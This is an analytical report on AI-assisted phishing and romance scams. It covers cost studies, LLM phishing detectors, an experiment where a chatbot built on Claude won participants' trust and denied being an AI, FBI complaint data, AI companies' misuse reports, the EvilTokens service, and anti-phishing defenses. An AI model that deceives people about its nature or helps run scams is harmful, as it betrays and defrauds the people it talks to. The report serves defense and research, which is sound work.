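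The researchers estimated that building the tool would also take 260 hours of work, or $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. At the average world wage, a scammer would have to target about 9,900 people to recover the cost. That number falls to about 2,800 if the chance of making money from a click is as high as 7.9%, and rises to almost 46,000 if it is as low as 0.6%.

The chance that a click leads to money is the weakest number in the model. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, 44% of the people who clicked then entered data. This suggests that phishing clicks may be worth more than marketing clicks, but an attacker still has to turn a password into money, and the emails sent to the university's staff seemed to come from colleagues. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the researchers expect its profit estimates to be too high.

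Czybik and colleagues' cost figures rely on fewer assumptions. Producing 4,010 personalized emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $120, including web searches. At $0.03 per email and a click rate of 10.4%, each click cost about $0.29.

The study's expert needed seven minutes per email. At $15 an hour, that is $1.75 per email and about $7.20 per click, even though the expert's emails had a much higher click rate. To match the LLMs on cost per click, the expert would have had to work for about 60 cents an hour.

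This is the best evidence for Francia and colleagues' argument about cost. At TU Braunschweig, AI was clearly worse than a skilled person at writing phishing emails, but at that wage it was still about 25 times cheaper per click. The argument is weaker when a scammer has only a few valuable targets. For an attack on one particular executive, raising the chance of a click from 10% to 24% is easily worth another $1.72.

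### LLMs as phishing detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could recognize phishing. They first tested five models on 20 emails, and the models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly, but Mistral's model flagged many legitimate emails as suspicious.

In a larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 381 emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a score above 50 as a detection.

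| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails from the click experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI emails to invented people | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude detected 97.25% of the phishing emails. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to detect.

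GPT-4o missed most of the personalized emails. A lower cutoff would not have helped much, because its scores for the AI emails from the experiment (32 on average) and for legitimate emails (22 on average) overlapped too much to separate the two cleanly. Claude's averages were 83 and 15. In 2024, one leading model was very good at this task and another was poor, so a general claim that LLMs could or could not detect phishing would have been misleading.

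Claude classified all 18 legitimate emails correctly, but 18 is too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 20 legitimate emails would still get all 18 right about 40% of the time. If that detector screened 1,000 emails, 10 of them phishing, and caught all 10, it would also flag about 50 legitimate ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false. A useful test would need hundreds or thousands of legitimate emails from many people's inboxes, and these 18 all came from the researchers' own.

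The 363 phishing emails were also limited in variety, because the team's own tool produced 301 of them with a single set of instructions. Claude may therefore have had to recognize only one style. Claude could also see the sender's address, and often gave it as a reason for suspicion. Emails from hijacked internal accounts, like the ones that Bethany and colleagues simulated, would not contain that clue.

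### A week of conversation

All of these experiments, like BYU's, tested single messages with a link. Many scams instead begin with a harmless message that invites a reply. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks gaining someone's trust, as a friend or romantic partner, before persuading them to put money into a fake investment.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot could handle the trust-building stage. The researchers, from universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel, told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Unknown to the participants, one partner was a person and the other was a chatbot built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations were friendly, not romantic.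 Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 10 participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%).

The p-value for that gap depends on how many people agreed to both requests. It is about 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the chatbot's, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The result for trust is stronger. Participants rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires, and the chatbot scored higher, with a p-value of 0.007.

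The two requests also differed. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful, and the design cannot separate that from greater trust. A better test would have swapped the apps for half of the participants.

The human partners may not have been very strong opponents, because they were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the chatbot, and some described it as positive, caring and a good listener. Few people could give that much attention to one stranger, let alone to dozens at once, so software may have an advantage in long conversations that doesn't show up in a single text.

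Participants also had to keep talking for a week, which real victims don't have to do, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of the share of people who would lose money to such a chatbot.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. BYU's targets labeled 52% of individual messages correctly. A week of conversation contains many more clues than a text message, and choosing between two partners is easier than labeling 12 messages. Gressel and colleagues attributed the accuracy to hindsight, since people may reinterpret odd moments once they know that an AI was involved. Either way, the clues had not been enough to make people act during the week. The chatbot at times forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted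 its excuses. One participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed the denial.

Automatic filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The filters flagged some conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's filter had flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which rely on urgent and threatening language. The early weeks of a romance-baiting scam contain little such language. In the real operations the team investigated, a senior scammer took over the conversation before the victim was pressed to invest.

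## What records of real attacks show

Experiments can measure how well AI-written phishing works on recipients, but not how often criminals send it or how much their victims lose. Evidence on both comes from crime complaints and from companies that have caught criminals misusing their products.

### Phishing complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025 and reported losing $215.8 million. The category covers emails, texts and phone calls.

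| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

Over two years, complaints fell by 36% while losses grew more than elevenfold. That is roughly what would happen if scammers had switched from mass mailings to fewer, more convincing messages.

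But the people filing the complaints also seem to have changed. Those aged 60 or over filed 1% of the phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Scammers were already targeting older people in 2023, when the same age group filed 47% of the complaints about fake technical support. The increase more likely comes from a change in who reports phishing or in how the FBI records it, and either could also have affected the reported losses.

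A small number of large losses also pull up the average. About 4% of the 2025 phishing complaints involved cryptocurrency, and they accounted for $111 million, or just over half of the losses. These complaints averaged about $15,500 each, compared with about $570 for the rest. Cryptocurrency can't explain the whole increase, though, because losses from the other complaints alone exceeded all phishing losses in 2024.

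Phishing is the most common type of complaint to the FBI, but it accounts for only about 1% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime in 2025, and it isn't among the ten costliest types. One reason is that the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. Fake cryptocurrency investments, for example, cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says these scams often begin with a text message. Such a loss would normally count as investment fraud, even if it started with a phishing text.

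The same goes for business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate an email account to redirect a company's payments. It cost victims $3.0 billion. The phishing total therefore leaves out much of the money people lose to deceptive messages.

Complaint totals also leave out victims who don't file one. Some are embarrassed, some don't expect to get their money back, and others never connect a theft with a link they clicked weeks earlier. If the share of victims who report changes, the totals can rise or fall even when the amount of crime stays the same.

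### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's 2025 report was its first with a section on AI. It included 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of those losses. Only 803 of the complaints were about phishing, with losses of $10.3 million. These made up 0.4% of all phishing complaints and 4.8% of all phishing losses.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling." A good argument for this is that few victims can tell whether an AI wrote to them. The FBI similarly infers that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved" from the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses. But the same gap would appear if most investment scams didn't involve AI.

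The figure could also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI. A complaint about a fake AI trading program could qualify even if a person wrote every message to the victim. So could a complaint from a victim who wrongly guessed that AI wrote the messages. People often make this mistake, and targets in the BYU study labeled 48% of the students' messages as AI-written.

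The breakdown by crime type is incomplete too. The types in the FBI's AI table add up to about 13,500 complaints, which leaves almost 8,900 without a listed type. Some of those may have been phishing.

The average loss in phishing complaints that mention AI is about $12,800, roughly 12 times the average in other phishing complaints. Scams using AI may be more damaging. Another possible explanation is that people who lose a lot of money write longer complaints and think harder about how the scammer fooled them, so they may be more likely to mention AI.

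### What AI companies found on their own systems

AI companies' reports are the most direct evidence that criminals use LLMs for phishing, because the companies can see what people ask their models to write, while victims see only the finished message. In August 2025, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to draft tailored phishing emails with Claude (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, 2025). The case studies Anthropic (2025) published that month also include a romance scam chatbot and a criminal who used AI to profile victims from stolen data.

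Most of the criminals in these reports added AI to scams they were already running. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one such scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that used AI to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI for scripts, impersonation, translation and talking to victims.

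Some groups have since automated more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, whose operators used ChatGPT themselves and also ran an automated chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep talking.

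The studio still hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make. The scale is consistent with Gressel and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can win someone's trust over a week of conversation. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the users lost.

In Anthropic's clearest phishing case, a Russian espionage group used AI to set up the websites and servers for its phishing campaigns, send the emails and check which attacks had succeeded. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the automated process. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole email from at least eight. Stealing government email can do serious harm without anyone losing money, so a case like this might never appear in fraud statistics.

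Anthropic writes that the attacks in its report were familiar but that AI had changed their economics by reducing the skill and labor each campaign needed, while the potential payoff stayed much the same. This agrees with the cost argument from the phishing experiments. But Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse," so they can't show how common such operations are. AI companies also have an interest in showing that they catch criminals, and their reports cover only those they caught.

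*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year.

The sample used by Guru and colleagues is a poor guide to phishing in general. It includes only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and 80% of those had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers. The company may never notice a scammer who asks for one polite email about an unpaid invoice, because the request looks much like an office worker's. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that criminals have moved on to more serious uses of AI, which may be true of the group in this sample but can't be assumed of scammers in general.

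Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may deliberately choose open-source ones. A fall in phishing with Claude could therefore mean that there is less AI phishing, that safeguards have improved or that criminals have moved to other models.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens was a service that sold ready-made phishing tools to other criminals. Its customers used device code phishing, which tricked people into approving an attacker's access to their Microsoft 365 accounts through a genuine sign-in process, so the attacker didn't need to steal a password. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes EvilTokens as one of the top services of its kind, with "AI-assisted lures" and automated infrastructure.

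According to Paubox, the service launched on the messaging app Telegram in mid-February 2026, and within five weeks its customers had broken into more than 340 organizations in five countries. Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September. In *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. In *See No EvilTokens*, Daniel, Johnson and colleagues (2026) at SpyCloud, a security company that was one of the partners, counted more than 8,700 compromised accounts in their own data. None of these figures measures financial losses.

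AI's part was to write the messages. Paubox says no two were identical, which makes it harder for filters to catch them by looking for repeated text. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) also credits the AI-powered service with getting past multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many accounts require at sign-in. But the sign-in trick made that possible, and it would have worked the same way with a message written by a person.

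The 1,380% in the headline comes from Huntress, a company that sells defenses against such attacks. Paubox explains that the figure measures device code phishing, a single technique, and compares the second half of 2025 with the first four months of 2026. SC Media presents it as growth in EvilTokens' own attacks since the previous year, which is impossible because the service launched in February 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, also attributes the increase to the group in the headline.

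An increase of 1,380% means almost 15 times as many attacks. The percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were to begin with, and a rare technique can easily grow that much. More than half of the incidents came from two large waves. Without them, the increase would have been at most about 640%, which is still very fast growth.

SC Media attributes the growth largely to AI. Another security company, mnemonic, offers a simpler explanation in *EvilTokens*. Device code phishing used to require more manual work, and services like EvilTokens packaged it so that more criminals could use it. Customers also seem to have been paying for more than the writing, since subscriptions cost between $600 and $1,500, while an LLM can research and write a personalized email for a few cents.

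Both explanations may be partly right, because unique messages are more useful to a criminal who also has a working kit. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the service's customers who used the AI feature with those who didn't. The seized websites might contain records that make this possible.

### Whether AI has increased losses

AI's ability to write good phishing messages has increased the total harm only if criminals use it and it brings them victims or money they wouldn't otherwise have got. The company reports establish that criminals use it, but the evidence for extra victims is much weaker.

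If AI had only replaced human writers, scammers would spend less on writing and earn higher profits, but victims would lose no more than before. Total losses would rise only if scammers used the savings to reach more people, or if the AI messages worked better. Good evidence that AI had increased losses would include a growing share of AI-written messages among the phishing people receive, and more victims per thousand messages. Researchers can't calculate either number from complaints to the FBI, which don't include the messages that failed.

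The timing of the losses offers some support to sceptics, because losses grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 than after it. Total losses reported to IC3 rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and have risen by between 21% and 33% a year since then. In dollars, however, the two largest increases were the most recent, at $4.1 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025, so the timing doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

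Comparing types of crime is another rough test. If better writing were driving the growth, losses should have risen most in the crimes that depend on good writing.

| Crime type | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% | 2.0% |
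| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 7.3% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% | 0.9% |
| Fake technical support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% | 0.9% |

Losses from business email compromise grew by only 3% in two years, less than inflation. This is the hardest figure to reconcile with the idea that AI writing has already caused a surge in losses, because this fraud often depends on a convincing, personalized email to someone at work, the kind of message LLMs wrote well in the experiments. Losses to fake technical support more than doubled, although few of those complaints mention AI.

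This evidence isn't decisive either. Companies may have become more careful about payments, in which case losses to business email compromise might have fallen without AI. Mentions of AI are also an unreliable measure of its use.

Phishing kits and stolen data could produce many of the same trends. Even without an LLM, a kit lets people with little technical skill run attacks that once required an expert. Stolen customer records give scammers accurate personal details, which probably matter more than fluent writing, judging by BYU's follow-up study. Complaints to IC3 about breaches of personal data rose 21% between 2023 and 2025.

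Cheap labor also limits how much money AI can save scammers. The FBI says criminal organizations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to work in them. An organization that pays its writers almost nothing saves less by replacing them with software than the calculations based on ordinary wages suggest. It may still want AI to translate messages or keep more conversations going at once.

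These other causes aren't fully separate from AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies and steal customer data on a large scale, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from one technology provider. If scammers later use such records to write more convincing messages, AI will have contributed to the harm even if a person writes every word, and counting only AI-written messages would miss that.

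## Which defenses have been tested, and how well they work

In the journal paper, Francia and colleagues advise people to avoid scams by checking whether the sender, channel, request and web address match what they would expect, rather than asking whether a message "sounds like AI". KSL reported more specific tips from the BYU researchers, such as typing a website's address instead of following a link.

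The researchers didn't test any of this advice. They gave the targets no instructions on spotting scams, so they couldn't compare people who got advice with people who didn't. Most of the tips still have some connection to what people said or did in the BYU studies.

| Advice | Related finding |
|---|---|
| Don't judge a message by its style | Targets identified the source of 52% of messages, about as many as by guessing |
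| Don't trust a message because it contains personal details | 17 of 25 targets said accurate details made a message more convincing |
| Type the web address yourself | Some targets trusted poor signs of safety, such as "https" or their own name in a link |
| Contact the supposed sender through a channel you already know | Seven targets found a message more convincing because the sender seemed familiar or plausible |
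| Don't give out codes or passwords on an unexpected request | None, because the study ended at the intended click |
| Report the message | None in the text message study, but the follow-up study asked about reporting |

The advice about style has the best support. No BYU finding supports the tip about codes and passwords, but it may be the most useful, because in many scams a click alone does little harm and the loss comes from what the victim types next.

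In the follow-up study of workplace emails, Francia and colleagues had participants choose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Among those who wouldn't open the link, reporting became less common and deletion more common as the emails became more personalized. If employees do the same at work, security teams will hear least about the most personalized attacks. But participants could pick only one action, while employees can report an email and then delete it.

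KSL also relayed a suggestion to check links on websites such as VirusTotal. These sites rely largely on records of known malicious pages, so a warning is useful, but a clean result is weak evidence that a new page is safe.

The researchers recommend that training use realistic workplace scenarios, because messages about work were the most convincing. Several targets said taking part had made them more aware of how good personalized phishing can be. Larger studies give some reason to doubt that such awareness prevents many clicks.

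### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. For eight months in 2023, the organization sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten.

The organization randomly divided the employees into five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked a phishing link, and the control group saw only an error message. The pages were either static or interactive and gave either general tips or tips about the email the employee had just fallen for. No version was consistently the best.

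| Subject of the email | Clicked: no training | Clicked: training (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, preventing about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails and leaving about 120. This effect is small, and far smaller than the effect of which email people received, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for which emails people received and other differences, the researchers found that training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 13.7%.

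One reason for the small effect is that employees saw a training page only if they clicked. Fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, so the rest got no training that month. But 56% clicked at least once over the eight months, so many who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones.

Even when employees reached a training page, more than half of the visits ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an organization gains by running such a program, which may be much less than a person gains by studying the material.

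Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link afterwards than those who received interactive training but never finished it. The training may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because employees who completed static training did no better than those who didn't. But employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive session, and only had to click a button at the bottom of the page to complete a static one. Completing the interactive version may therefore be a better sign of a careful person.

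The researchers also looked at the annual security course that all employees must take. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it almost a year earlier. Ho and colleagues reason that any benefit should have faded over that time, as it did in earlier studies. But a benefit that lasted all year would produce the same pattern, and they couldn't rule that out without an untrained group to compare with.

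### Other evidence on training

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested whether training helps when employees are required to take it rather than free to skip it. They randomly assigned employees at an American financial technology company to a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 employees who finished the study then received one simulated phishing email.

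Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email. But the control group had only 462 people, so the estimated effect on clicking has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way. The researchers could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Click rates differed much more clearly between emails, at 7.0% for the easy ones and 15.0% for the hard ones.

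Ho and colleagues also discuss two experiments by Lain and others. In the first, employees who received training did worse than those who received none. In the second, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, training helped a little, but no more than emails that warned employees of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit of training may come from reminding employees that phishing exists.

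*Breaking Bad Email Habits* reports on repeat clicking across 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university. Staff who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. The rest, an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 points, is the effect of clicking and seeing the training page, which on average made another click slightly more likely.

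Pages that encouraged people to report phishing largely removed this increase. This result could help people design such pages, but it is not strong evidence. Each page accompanied only one phishing email, so differences between the 17 emails could explain some of the apparent differences between the pages.

### The case for training

SC Media asked Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which sells security training, to respond to the San Diego trial. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes admits he is biased but argues that such studies are too limited and never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with simulated phishing at least once a month. But UC San Diego Health did send simulated phishing about once a month, and its annual course used KnowBe4's material.

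Grimes relies mainly on results from KnowBe4's customers. In its latest figures, from 42 million simulated attacks, KnowBe4 (2026) puts the share of employees likely to fall for phishing at 33.2% before training and 4.2% after a year. The company calls this a 79% reduction, although a drop from 33.2% to 4.2% is 87%.

The announcement mentions no control group, and the San Diego trial shows how misleading a comparison over time can be without one. If UC San Diego Health had tested its control group with the vacation email first and the Outlook email last, the click rate would have fallen from 31.0% to 1.6%. That is a bigger improvement than KnowBe4 reports, even though the exercises gave this group no phishing training. Click rates may also fall because employees learn to recognize a vendor's templates, or because those most likely to click leave the company. KnowBe4's customers may really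 have improved, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to training.

Beauceron Security, another training company, argues more modestly in *Why Bad Awareness Training Fails* that the San Diego trial shows only that badly delivered training doesn't work. Ho and colleagues mostly agree, since they limit their conclusion to training as organizations commonly deploy it and say very different methods might do better.

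Laboratory research provides some support for this. CREST's *Phishing your staff* describes an experiment in which simulated phishing with brief training changed people's behavior without harming their wellbeing. However, laboratory volunteers have set aside time to take part, while the hospital employees closed the page within seconds. A company offered a better program would do well to ask for results from a controlled trial in an ordinary workplace.

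### Counting passwords and reports as well as clicks

All these studies use clicks as a main measure of success. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that argues for also counting how often people give away passwords and how often they report an attack.

The analysis comes from Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. According to its *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, 2.47 million simulations were sent across its platform in 12 months. The findings come from 648 organizations with a complete year of data. The main trend is based on 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of that total, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*.

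Clicks peaked about six months into the programs, when the tests were most frequent and about half of them were hard. By 12 months, clicks had fallen by 27% from the peak, surrendered passwords by 41% and reports by 19%. Employees were by then reporting suspicious emails almost twice as often as they clicked, which Pistachio calls a shift towards vigilance. But between six and 12 months, that ratio improved only because clicks fell faster than reports.

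The company's trend is also hard to interpret because the organizations at each stage were not all the same. Employees also received 20% fewer simulations at 12 months (2.8 each) than at six (3.5), which by itself would reduce the number who clicked at least once.

Pistachio's trend is weak evidence that programs work, but its basic argument is sound because clicking a link is very different from giving away a password. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives figures from Fortra, another security company, on 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. It reports that 5.42% of recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or roughly one in three of those who clicked. A program that taught people to stop at the fake login page could prevent most of the harm without changing the click rate.

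When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can protect many others by removing copies from their inboxes and blocking the link. Rozema and Davis examined cases in which one email was sent to one group, and found that in 36% to 55% of them, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked.

Employee reporting works best against mass mailings. In the university data, employees reported 5.6% of simulated phishing emails. If each recipient independently has a 5.6% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one person reports it is 99.7% with 100 recipients, about 68% with 20, and 5.6% with one. AI makes it easy to send everyone a different message. A report of one message may then do little to help identify the others, unless they share a link or a sender.

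### Measures that work whoever wrote the message

Ho and colleagues suggest that an organization with a limited budget may get more from technical measures than from training. They name hardware-based multi-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They didn't test either measure, so they base their recommendation on how the measures work. In its column *Ask a security trainer*, Freedom of the Press Foundation similarly argues that the core defenses against email phishing still apply now that scammers use AI.

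| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Value against text scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and security keys | A fake website capturing a usable login | Weaker backup sign-in methods, requests for money or other information | Same as for email |
| Password manager | Automatic entry of a password on a fake website | People typing or pasting the password themselves | Same as for email |
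| Email sender authentication | Someone faking an organization's exact email domain | Lookalike domains and hijacked accounts | None |
| Filtering | Delivery of the message, or access to a known malicious page | New pages and messages that look ordinary | Lower, especially for encrypted messages |
| Separate confirmation of payments | The transfer of money | Victims who trust the scammer enough to confirm | Same as for email |

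A passkey is a sign-in credential stored on a phone or computer or synced between a person's devices. A security key is a small physical device that does the same job. Both work roughly as follows:

1. When someone sets up a passkey for a website, their device creates two linked numbers called keys. It sends one to the website and keeps the other secret.
2. At each sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, and the browser passes it to the device with the address of the site the person is actually visiting.
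3. If the address matches the one from step 1, the device uses its secret key to sign the challenge, and the website checks the signature.

A fake website's address doesn't match the real one, so the device has no passkey to offer, however convincing the message was. The person doesn't need to notice anything wrong.

Security codes sent by text don't have this property. A person can type a code into a fake page, and the scammer's software, called a reverse proxy, can pass it to the real website within seconds. Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven* cites a 139% increase in the use of reverse proxies to steal Microsoft 365 logins. The figure comes from a company that sells defenses and doesn't show how common the attack is, but it is consistent with this weakness in codes.

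The paper recommends hardware-based authentication, but UC San Diego announced that the researchers recommend "two-factor authentication for hardware and applications," which could include codes sent by text.

A scammer can get around a passkey if the website lets people who have lost theirs sign in with a password, because the scammer can ask for the password instead. Passkeys also don't stop attacks like those of EvilTokens, which had victims approve the attacker's access through Microsoft's genuine sign-in process. The passkey works normally in such an attack because the web address is the right one. An employer can reduce this risk by switching off device code sign-in for people who don't need it.

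Sender authentication works at an earlier step. Rozema and Davis describe three common standards: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. An organization uses SPF to list the servers allowed to send its email, DKIM to add a digital signature, and DMARC to tell receiving servers what to do when a message that uses its name fails these checks. The standards make it harder to send an email that appears to come from an organization's exact address, but they don't stop scammers who register a similar address or take over a real account.

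Recipients have no reliable way to check who sent a text message. In many countries a scammer can fake the number or name that appears above a text, and a phone may then place the scam text in the same thread as genuine messages from a bank.

Filters check a message's content, links and origin for signs of a scam. They stop much ordinary spam, but the filter at TU Braunschweig missed almost every email in the phishing experiment there. Heiding and colleagues' tests with Claude suggest that LLMs may make better filters. A filter that blocked messages just for being written by AI would block many legitimate ones. Phone companies can block known scam links in texts, but they can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so those can only be filtered on the phone.

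None of the sign-in measures helps when a scammer asks for money, because the victim signs in to their real bank account with a real passkey and makes the transfer. This is a large gap, since victims reported losing about 14 times as much in 2025 to business email compromise as to the crimes the FBI classifies as phishing.

A company's natural safeguards are to confirm any new payment details by calling a number already on file and to have a second person approve large transfers. For individuals, contacting the supposed sender works when the scammer is impersonating someone real, but not in a romance-baiting scam, where the victim has only ever known the scammer. A delay on large payments or a talk with a friend is more likely to help there.

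### A text about payroll

Suppose an employee gets a text from an unfamiliar number. The sender mentions a real colleague from the same office and asks the employee to open a link and check their payroll details before payday.

Mentioning a colleague's name probably makes a phishing message more convincing. In the BYU follow-up, emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker drew more intended clicks than emails from a department. But the name is poor evidence that a message is genuine, because a scammer could have found it on the company's website or LinkedIn.

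The employee can ask whether the payroll office has ever sent texts, and why it would need this information now. They can also check the link, but judging it takes some knowledge. One BYU target was rightly suspicious of an address containing "google.com.org," because whoever controls com.org, not Google, would control that site. On a phone, the end of a long address may not be visible.

The employee can ignore the link and open the payroll website from a bookmark, or call the payroll office on the number in the staff directory. They will find out about any real problem that way, so they don't have to work out whether the text is genuine. They should then report the text, since colleagues may have received similar ones.

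If the employee clicks anyway, what happens next depends mostly on how they sign in to payroll:

- With a passkey and no weaker backup, the fake page can't capture a login that works.
- With a password manager, the password doesn't fill in automatically. This is a useful warning, provided the employee doesn't paste the password in by hand.
- With a password and a code sent by text, the employee may hand over both, and the scammer can sign in at once.

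A passkey would not help if the page only asked for a bank account number and a Social Security number. The employee would have to recognize that the request was fraudulent, or follow the rule against giving such details in response to an unexpected request.

A scammer who gets into the payroll account will probably try to redirect the employee's wages. The employer can make this harder by asking for the passkey again before any change of bank details, notifying the employee at their existing email address, and confirming the change by phone before paying into the new account. If the employee reports the click the same day, the payroll office has time to lock the scammer out and restore the old bank details before payday.
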